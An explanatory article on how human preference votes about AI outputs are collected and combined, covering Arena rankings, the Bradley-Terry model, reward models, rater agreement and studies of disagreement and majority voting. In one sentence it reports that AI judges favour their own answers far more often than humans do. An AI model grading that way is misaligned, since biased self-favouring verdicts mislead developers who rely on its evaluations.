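# Majority votes and multi-dimensional standards in evaluating human preferences for AI outputs

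## How are human preferences collected and turned into one verdict?

Human preference evaluation means asking people which outputs of an AI system are better and using their answers to train, rank or check such systems. Developers apply it mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write answers to users' prompts. A program can check some answers, such as a sum or a piece of code, but a condolence letter or a summary has no single correct answer, so developers ask people to judge it. They nearly always use pairwise comparison, in which a rater, meaning anyone who judges AI outputs, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

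Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on training with human feedback, gives the usual reason for asking people to compare two answers: they can say which is better long before they could write the better one. Many people's choices must then be combined into one label, score or place in a ranking. This step gets less attention, and there is more than one way to do it.

### One prompt, two poems

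Lambert gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem rhymes in couplets throughout, while the other rhymes loosely and plays on the fish's three-second memory. Sensible people could choose either.

The rating interface determines what a rater can record about the poems. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where anyone can compare language models for free, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Hired raters often get a finer scale. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), they compared summaries of Reddit posts on a nine-point scale, from confidence in one summary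 to confidence in the other. Anthropic's early comparisons used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to choose a side. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which removes the difference between a strong preference and a slight one.

Suppose three raters compare the goldfish poems and two prefer the couplets. If the developer records only that the couplets won, that record is a majority label, the single verdict kept for an item after several raters have voted on it.

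Arena does not take a majority, because only the visitor who asked for the poem votes on those two poems. The vote counts as one win for one model over another. Arena then pools its votes, meaning that it puts individual votes into one statistical model without first taking a majority on each item. By 22 November 2026, its text ranking alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Pooling and majority voting can give quite different results from the same votes. If three raters judge 100 pairs of answers from models A and B and split two to one for A every time, A wins 100% of the pairs by majority label but 67% of the 300 pooled votes.

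Raters can also score one answer by itself on a numerical scale. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected ratings of overall quality from 1 to 7 in addition to comparisons. A rating can show how good each answer is, whereas a comparison produces a winner even if both poems are dreadful. But raters apply the scale differently, so one rater's 5 may be another's 3. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, said they used pairs because they could not hold so many users to one grading standard.

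The standard people judge by also changes over time, even within one person. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters were asked to compare two answers, but they could also choose "both are bad", which is an absolute rating. That option received 17.1% of the votes overall, and its share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose among returning voters too, so changes in who was voting cannot fully explain the increase. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. This is good evidence for asking people to compare answers rather than rate them, at least when the judgments come from different months.

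### From votes to scores

To turn pooled votes into a ranking, Arena and most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option one score, r, and derives the chance that A beats B from the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two models with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions. A computer searches for the scores that make the votes people cast most probable. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

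Leaderboards usually convert these scores to the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale the formula becomes 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap in points, and one unit of r equals about 174 points. If a model wins 64% of its comparisons with another, its odds of winning are 0.64/0.36, or 1.78. The natural logarithm of 1.78 is 0.575, and multiplying that by 174 gives a gap of 100 points. Gaps add up, so if A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared the two. This means the method doesn't need a comparison of every pair, but it relies on the strong assumption that all models can be placed on a single line.

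A small gap in points means that the higher-ranked model is expected to win only slightly more than half the time. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1,527 points. Its 7-point lead over the runner-up corresponds to winning about 51% of the time, and its 26-point lead over the model in tenth place corresponds to about 54%. Because such gaps are small, Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, which shows the best and worst positions the model could hold given the margins of error on all the scores.

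Arena first used the Elo system, which adjusts ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. This weighting suits chess players who improve over time, but most of the language models don't change after release. In December 2023, Arena therefore switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, so their order no longer matters, and reported steadier ratings.

### Where the results go

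The most consequential use is the reward model, a model that developers train on human judgments to score answers, and whose scores then guide the training of an AI system. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields many comparisons. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Its training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with one change: r now belongs to a piece of text instead of a competitor. For each pair, the training penalty is

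−log P(chosen beats rejected)

which is small when the reward model puts the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large when it has them the wrong way round. OpenAI then trained the language model itself to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training group 72.4% of the time and those of raters outside it 69.6% of the time, so they had not simply memorized their raters' habits.

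People often compare this process to an election, and Bradley-Terry fitting is formally related to an old voting rule, the Borda count. But Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that the two differ. Voters usually face the same short list of candidates, whereas each rater sees a small and different sample of answers. An election also produces a winner from that list, while the developer wants a score for answers that nobody has seen yet. The reward model carries the raters' mistakes and disagreements over to new text.

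Leaderboards are the most public use of human preferences. The Arena format has spread to code completion, questions about scientific literature and, with *DSArena* (2026), whole data-analysis reports. Leaderboard votes can also be used for training. Arena (2026) used 5 million of them, together with written criteria, to improve image generators.

Developers also use human verdicts to check AI judges, language models that compare or score answers in place of a human rater. These judges are fast and cheap, and developers usually test them by how often they agree with people. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, collected four human judgments on each pair of answers for this purpose. The humans agreed with one another about 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the kind of task, so a judge that matched people 70% of the time would be doing about as well as a person.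 *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, checked its AI judges on pairs where all three raters had agreed. This makes the human verdicts more reliable but removes the hard cases, and a judge that does well on unanimous pairs may do much worse on the rest. Agreement rates can also hide a consistent bias. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

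### Why take a majority?

The oldest argument for majority voting is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose three raters each pick the right answer 70% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single rater. Larger groups do even better, though each extra rater adds less.

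| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

The theorem requires three conditions. First, there must be a right answer, which is plausible for a question about drug doses but doubtful for a goldfish poem. Second, the raters' errors must be independent. If all three raters mistake a confident tone for knowledge on the same items, their votes are no more informative than one vote, and the majority's accuracy stays at 70%. Third, raters must do better than chance. If they do worse, perhaps because an answer contains a plausible mistake that only a specialist would catch, adding raters makes the verdict worse, as the bottom row of the table shows.

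In Stiennon and colleagues' study, single raters agreed with the researchers on 72% of summary comparisons, and the most common label among three raters agreed with them on 77%. If the researchers had been infallible and the raters' errors independent, the second figure should have been about 81%. Shared mistakes among the raters could explain the shortfall, but so could the researchers' own errors, since researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on a related sample. If everyone, rater or researcher, independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, two people would agree on 72% of pairs (0.83² + 0.17²), and a majority of three raters would agree with a researcher on 78%, close to the observed 77%.

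So these numbers fit Condorcet's assumptions well, but they would be the same if there were no right answers and people split 83 to 17 on each pair as a matter of taste.

Majority votes are easy to explain, limit the effect of one careless rater, and don't require raters to agree on what a score of 5 means. But three votes on one pair cost as much as single votes on three pairs. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one vote per pair. They also found that removing low-confidence labels made their reward model worse, which suggests that a large, noisy dataset can work better than a small, clean one for learning a general pattern. Majority labels make more sense when a particular item needs a reliable answer, as in a test set for AI judges.

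### Agreement is not accuracy

Raw agreement figures flatter raters, because two people who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters agree on 70% of pairs and each picks each option half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.40. If both instead choose option A 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same 70% yields a kappa of only 0.06. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.45 if they chose between two options and picked each equally often.

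Kappa measures reliability, which is how consistently raters, or the same rater at different times, give the same judgment. Validity is how well a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture, and no agreement figure can establish it. Three raters who always choose the longer answer will have a perfect kappa, but their votes won't help anyone tell which answer is true. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) contains an early warning that when the same raters both train a model and grade it, good grades show that the model has learned to please them, but not that their judgments capture what matters. The worry was justified, as Stiennon and colleagues report that raters in that project approved of summaries the researchers thought fairly poor.

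Checking whether votes are valid requires an outside standard, which takes a lot of work to produce. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 Arena comparisons again without seeing the original votes. The students looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The crowd agreed with these experts on 73% to 83% of comparisons. The two experts agreed with each other on 90% of the comparisons involving one weaker model and 79% of those involving another. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The crowd still ranked the models in the right order, but it understated how much better the stronger model was. GPT-4-Turbo beat the small open model Llama-2-13b in 81% of the crowd's votes and in 87% and 89% of the two experts'. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because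 the prompt had no right answer and either response could be defended as the better one.

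## Why do people disagree about which answer is better?

Using the majority vote as the label assumes that the outvoted rater is mistaken, which is sometimes true. But the two experts who rejudged Arena's votes disagreed mostly on prompts with no right answer. If that pattern is general, developers who discard minority votes lose information about what different people want. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the pattern holds elsewhere by examining the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had published only the combined verdicts.

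### How often raters split

The MultiPref dataset contains about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters judged each pair, choosing one answer or a tie and saying whether their favorite was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters per pair scored both answers from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness instead of choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues inferred a preference from the difference between the two scores, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant.

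A pair counted as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This rule leaves out pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent. Even so, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were divided. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so developers who used it saw less disagreement than there was among the raters.

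Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure penalizes each mismatch by the square of its size, so a four-step difference between two raters counts 16 times as much as a one-step difference. Disagreements over whether an answer was slightly or significantly better therefore explain little of the low agreement.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. Three of them then independently labeled the causes in 50 more pairs from each dataset to check their agreement. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, which is reasonable for a task this interpretive.

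| Class | Causes, with share of divided pairs in MultiPref / HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Underspecified prompt 20% / 22% | A user tells the AI to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes what such a server is like, and the other displays a command prompt. |
| Style | Length 38% / 44%; format 20% / 32%; aesthetic taste 14% / 22%; technical complexity 10% / 10% | A user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other 53. |
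| Refusals | Safety 16% / 0%; limits of the AI's abilities 4% / 4%; complying or refusing 5% / 4%; two different refusals 20% / 0% | A user wants ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer refuses and the other joins in. |
| Errors | False statements or broken output 14% / 24% | A user asks how to find a generator of a mathematical group. One answer offers the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. |

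The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which may be why some kinds of refusal caused disagreement there but not in HelpSteer2.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that raters favor longer answers on average, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.

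Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal taste, not mistakes. The evidence that mistakes aren't the main cause is good, since errors in the answers played a part in at most a quarter of the divided pairs. Even in those pairs, both raters may have noticed the error and disagreed about how much it mattered. The evidence for taste is weaker, because the labels describe how two answers differ, and nobody asked the raters for their reasons. In one MultiPref pair, a user has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wants an explanation. One answer brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and the other is simpler. Two raters might disagree because they like different amounts of physics. Or they might have pictured different users, and would have agreed if the prompt had said a twelve-year-old was asking.

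### What reward models learn from divided votes

Zhang and colleagues next trained several reward models on such data, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. A good reward model should give two answers very different scores when raters agree on the winner, and similar or equal scores when raters are divided.

One reward model was trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores after the raters' scores had been combined into a single label. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, 1.34 points apart when raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 points apart when most raters saw a tie. Training on every individual vote made the models less confident on all pairs, but it didn't help them tell divided pairs from agreed ones. A language model trained with these rewards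 would get almost as much reward for pleasing one group at another's expense as for doing something everybody likes.

Zhang and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a model detects disagreement. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as the sign of a divided pair. Every ordinary model they tested, including two large ones from other developers, scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

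If a model gives each answer a single score, it can represent an even split between raters only with equal scores, which is also how it represents two answers that nobody can tell apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a distribution of rewards. In one version, each answer gets a bell curve with an average and a spread, and a wide spread means people react to the answer very differently. The model subtracts one curve from the other to predict how many raters will give each verdict. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and above 1.5 as a significant one. Training adjusts the curves until these predictions match how the raters actually split.

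On MultiPref, this raised the AUROC to 0.615, from 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts how many raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the best ordinary model. The bell-curve models were as good as ordinary ones at predicting which answer raters preferred, but the version that predicts scores was about two percentage points worse.

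An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest, because the model would rank an agreed pair above a disputed one about a third of the time. The model is accurate enough to help a developer choose which items to send to extra raters, but not to identify by itself which votes reflect real disagreement.

AI judges often pick a winner even when people disagree. On MultiPref, an AI judge with a widely used prompt declared a winner on 73% of the pairs where raters agreed and 76% of the pairs where raters had significant preferences in both directions. When raters were divided between an answer that complied with a risky request and one that refused, the judge picked the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. On ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A developer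 who builds an assistant that is cautious or asks questions will lose points on such a test for a policy that many people support.

Zhang and colleagues then used their HelpSteer2 model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark with an AI judge. Twenty-one of them involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge favored compliance every time. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general tests of ability.

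### Is every vote a preference?

All of this assumes that a vote reflects what the rater actually prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers should check this before they decide how to combine votes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making, and distinguish four kinds of response.

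Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described them in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost uncorrelated. Researchers can test for them by giving a rater the same item again later.

A constructed preference is a judgment that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out at that moment. For example, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate. Researchers can test for constructed preferences by rewording an item without changing its meaning and checking whether people's choices change. People may also choose A over B but then give B the higher score, so inferring preferences from scores, as HelpSteer2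 does, may not produce the choices its raters would have made.

Measurement artifacts come from failures in the rating process, such as a rater misreading the task or giving a high score to an obviously broken answer. Researchers can detect these failures by including items with an unmistakable right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also count differences in how raters understand a criterion as measurement artifacts. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating items won't reveal this difference because each rater will answer consistently, so researchers have to interview raters or compare statistically how different groups use the criterion.

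A person's genuine preferences stay much the same when an item is repeated or reworded. They also fit with the person's related opinions and predict what the person chooses in practice.

To see whether these problems occur in AI data, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where the same person had rated the same answer, from the same model and to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35 points. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 at first and 54 later, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time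 and evasive the second.

These cases show that unstable ratings exist, but not how common they are, since Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. Their estimates of inconsistency among similar pairs in PRISM range from 20% to 55%, depending on which pairs they include. Their classification is also partly circular. They report that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, but one of their reasons for classifying an inconsistency as a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content.

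People who score answers inconsistently may still choose consistently between them. For example, someone unsure what score to give a greeting may still reliably prefer it to a rude reply. Among Arena's voters, choices between models were also more stable than absolute standards. A fair test of pairwise comparison would show raters the same pairs twice, but neither PRISM nor PluriHarms, the other dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used, consists of such pairs.

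In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline prompts. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar ones and found seven pairs. They judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words, and on these a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a prompt about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to one about manipulating the same controls. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but raters scored the milder one more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time.

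Widespread carelessness among these raters is unlikely. Ghafouri and colleagues note that Li and colleagues had excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters handled clear-cut items sensibly. However, someone can pass a few checks and still skim some of 150 prompts. Another problem is that only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The first reactor prompt tells the AI to ignore alarms, while the second is about maximizing power output. Their average scores were 80 and 65, so raters as a group thought the first was worse. They may have been responding to superficial wording or to a real difference in intent.

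### Filtering can remove opinions

If some responses are noise, an obvious remedy is to drop the raters who produce the most of it. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with PluriHarms, but without repeated items they needed an indirect measure of inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts:

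inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance for random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater treats prompts on the same theme alike. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

This interpretation is doubtful, because two prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose a rater's scores for random sets of prompts have an expected variance of 900, and the rater scores five prompts about child safety 10, 40, 60, 85 and 95 because some are innocent questions and others are not. The variance of those scores is 946, a ratio of 1.05. Another rater with the same baseline scores the five prompts 90, 90, 92, 93 and 95, and gets a ratio close to zero. By this measure, the second rater is more consistent, but the first may have read the prompts more carefully.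 PluriHarms covers a wide range of harm levels by design, so its prompts on a single theme could well differ this much.

The choice of filter also affects the verdicts. Raters whose inconsistency was below the median scored prompts 13 points more harmful than the other raters did. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure seems to combine two separate filters. In their appendix, 17 of the 150 labels flip when only the consistent raters vote and 11 flip when only the inconsistent ones do, which together make 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters probably flipped only about 11% of the labels (17 of 150), which is still a lot for a step many developers would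 regard as routine cleaning.

Since the removed raters were more permissive, filtering could well remove a legitimate view. Li and colleagues found that harm ratings vary with raters' traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. These effects are systematic but small. Raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits included, whereas features of the prompts explained 27%.

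Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits such as age, gender and political affiliation barely predict which raters are inconsistent. Filtering out inconsistent raters might therefore leave the demographic mix much the same while making the group stricter, and a developer who checked only demographics would miss the change. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

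Repeating identical items is a safer way to judge raters, because only the time of asking changes. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, and that each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a usable estimate. Developers could then give less weight to raters who often contradict themselves, and check whether this shifts the results in one direction.

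### Some subjects divide people more than others

If carelessness caused most disagreement, disagreement should be about equally common in every subject. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a group of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. The experts first practiced on 20 pairs and were told to read both reports in full and spend 10 to 15 minutes on each comparison.

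All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, where coin tosses would have produced 25%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428 overall. It was 0.503 for law, 0.476 for science, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If experts picked each side about equally often, two of them would agree on roughly 75% of the law pairs and 67% of the arts pairs.

This fits the idea that people agree more when they can check an answer, although the reports in the law pairs may also have differed more in quality. The difference between law and the arts is smaller than one might expect. Trained experts still disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments about law, and they agreed about the arts much more often than chance. Lv and colleagues had removed reports with evident factual errors and kept the two best for each question, so their experts compared reports that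 were closer in quality than a random pair would have been. The subject of a prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether its majority label can be trusted.

### Four kinds of disagreement and their remedies

Sorting disagreements by what would resolve them is useful in practice. The sorting should start with judgments that raters repeat when they see the same item again, because a rater who changes their answer has not yet settled on a preference.

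| Why raters disagree | Example | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | One rater misses a false claim about an algorithm | The rater's verdict changes after a fact check | Check facts and correct the vote |
| Missing information | Raters imagine different users asking about Schrödinger's cat | Agreement rises when the prompt says who is asking and why | Add context, or reward the AI for asking |
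| Different readings of a criterion | "Helpful" means informative to one rater and supportive to another | Agreement rises when the instructions define the word | Write a clearer standard with examples |
| Different values or tastes | One rater likes rhyming couplets and another finds them stiff | The split remains after all these steps | Record the split instead of keeping only the majority's choice |

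The wrong remedy can do harm while appearing to work. If a developer tells raters always to prefer the shorter answer, they will agree more often, but the people who wanted more detail will still want it. If a developer treats a factual error as a difference of opinion, they will keep votes for a false answer. Some disputes belong in more than one row. Raters who split over the video game about overthrowing the government may value caution differently, or they may disagree about whether anyone could misuse the answer, which is partly a question of fact.

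Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, but it is the hardest to classify. A rater who picks the 53-word answer about necklaces may like short answers, may think "helpful" means quick, or may imagine the question coming from someone in a shop, and the vote is the same in each case. Lv and colleagues required their experts to give the main reason for each choice in one to three sentences, but used these explanations only to audit the work. Developers could also use them to decide which remedy to try first.

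## What does a majority vote leave out?

A majority label records which answer won, but not how close the vote was, how much the choice mattered to each rater, or whether the losing answer was any good. Pooled votes keep the margin, but a ranking built from them can put an option first even though most people would vote against it.

### The margin

The majority label is A whether 51 or 99 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. In the Bradley-Terry model, the first split corresponds to a score gap of 0.04 and the second to a gap of 4.6. Training on the individual votes would push the scores toward those gaps, whereas training on majority labels pushes A's score as far above B's as possible in both cases.

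Majority labels are also unreliable when the public is closely split. If a developer picks three raters at random from a public that splits 51 to 49, their majority will match the public's favorite 51.5% of the time, so a second panel of three would reverse the label about half the time. If the public splits 99 to 1, the panel's majority will match the public's favorite 99.97% of the time.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined what models learn from majority-vote labels. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts that three crowdworkers each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three crowdworkers considered the post harmful and disagreed only on whether it was hate speech or merely offensive.

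The researchers trained one small language model on majority labels and another on the share of raters who chose each label, so that a 2–1 split became 67% and 33%. Both matched the majority label on about 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of divided ones. A third model, which learned to imitate 106 individual raters and averaged its predictions, did slightly worse on divided posts, at 55%. Keeping the split didn't make the models more accurate, but it made them less confident in their mistakes. When they mislabeled a post on the line between hateful and offensive, their average confidence was 71% with majority labels, 65% with vote shares and 50% with individual raters.

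The drop from 80% to 58% is weaker evidence against voting than it looks. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, and on a divided post three other raters might well have produced a different majority, so no model could score highly. Muhumuza and colleagues also report that the models' labels matched an outvoted rater's on only about 30% of divided posts, but one label can't match both sides of a 2–1 split, and a model trained on majority labels is meant to match the majority.

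HateXplain has no demographic information, so it is also unclear who the outvoted raters were. With three raters per post, the outvoted rater may have misread it. Raters highlighted the words behind their decision, and 73% of the pairs who chose different labels on these borderline posts had highlighted substantially the same words, which is some evidence against misreading. The study covers one dataset and did not test reward models, though Zhang and colleagues' reward models were similarly overconfident when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

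### How strongly people feel

The margin of a vote doesn't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from low-income families. Most are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80 of 100 users each gain 1 point of benefit from this change and the other 20 each lose 10. The change would win a vote 80 to 20 but leave users 120 points worse off in total.

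Developers usually pool votes without recording who cast them, which hides how strongly each person prefers an answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a slight preference sometimes picks the other answer, while someone with a strong preference almost never does. A 60–40 split in pooled votes could therefore mean that everybody leans slightly towards A, or that 60% of people strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that when people differ, no method can reliably rank answers by their average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many votes it has. A partial correction is possible if the developer can match each vote with another by the same person. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for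 asking about three answers at a time instead of two when raters differ.

Ignoring the strength of people's preferences can be reasonable. One person's "significantly better" may be another's "slightly better", just as with number scales, and people who know that strong opinions count for more have a reason to exaggerate. Giving each person one vote avoids both problems. The drawback is greatest when a choice matters little to most people and a great deal to a few, as with the Pell Grant.

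### More than one acceptable answer

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing a single winner discards answers that people would have accepted. It gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. A Malaysian could defend either 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

Twenty Malaysians judged AI-written answers to 107 prompts on topics where cultural, religious or regional background might affect what counts as acceptable. Each prompt had three answers and three raters. Raters marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason, rather than choosing a favorite. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two raters. On 21 prompts only one answer was, and on one prompt none were.

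Raters accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers, which is close to the actual 79%. The 79% therefore reflects how willing the raters were to accept answers in general, and it is not evidence that different answers appealed to different cultural groups.

Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner per prompt makes some answers look much more popular than they are. Majorities accepted the answer in position A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73, but A won 57 prompts, B 36 and C 14. Ties could explain most of this difference, since they are common with three raters and the researchers broke them by an arbitrary rule. If ties went to the earlier letter, random acceptance would produce about 56 wins for A, 31 for B and 19 for C. Even so, the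 result is a good reason to be wary of winners chosen by very small panels.

Someone can find two answers acceptable and still prefer one. The participants never said which answer they preferred, so the study can't show that a pairwise vote would have misrepresented them. A chatbot normally gives one answer at a time, and it is sensible to give the best-liked of several acceptable answers.

The information a majority vote leaves out matters more in training. A comparison shows only that the rejected answer did worse, so a good answer that came second gets the same label as an unacceptable one. If most raters chose 1957, a reward model would learn to mark down 1963 much as it marks down a mistake. Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which is better, would separate the two cases with little extra work. Sometimes the disagreement also suggests a better answer, which here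 would give both dates and explain them.

### Winning the vote while losing on every dimension

An overall vote also leaves out the reasons for it. Suppose five raters compare answers A and B on three dimensions, and each votes for the answer that is better on more of them.

| Rater | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Overall vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | A | B |
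| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| Majority | A, 3–2 | A, 3–2 | A, 3–2 | B, 3–2 |

Most raters prefer A on each of accuracy, clarity and tone, but B wins the overall vote three to two. Raters 1 to 3 each prefer B on two dimensions and A on one, so they vote for B. Raters 4 and 5 prefer A on all three dimensions, but they also get only one vote each. This is called the Ostrogorski paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties. According to *Two-stage discrete aggregation*, the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt, who named the paradox, published it in 1976 in a version with five kinds of voter, three issues and two parties.

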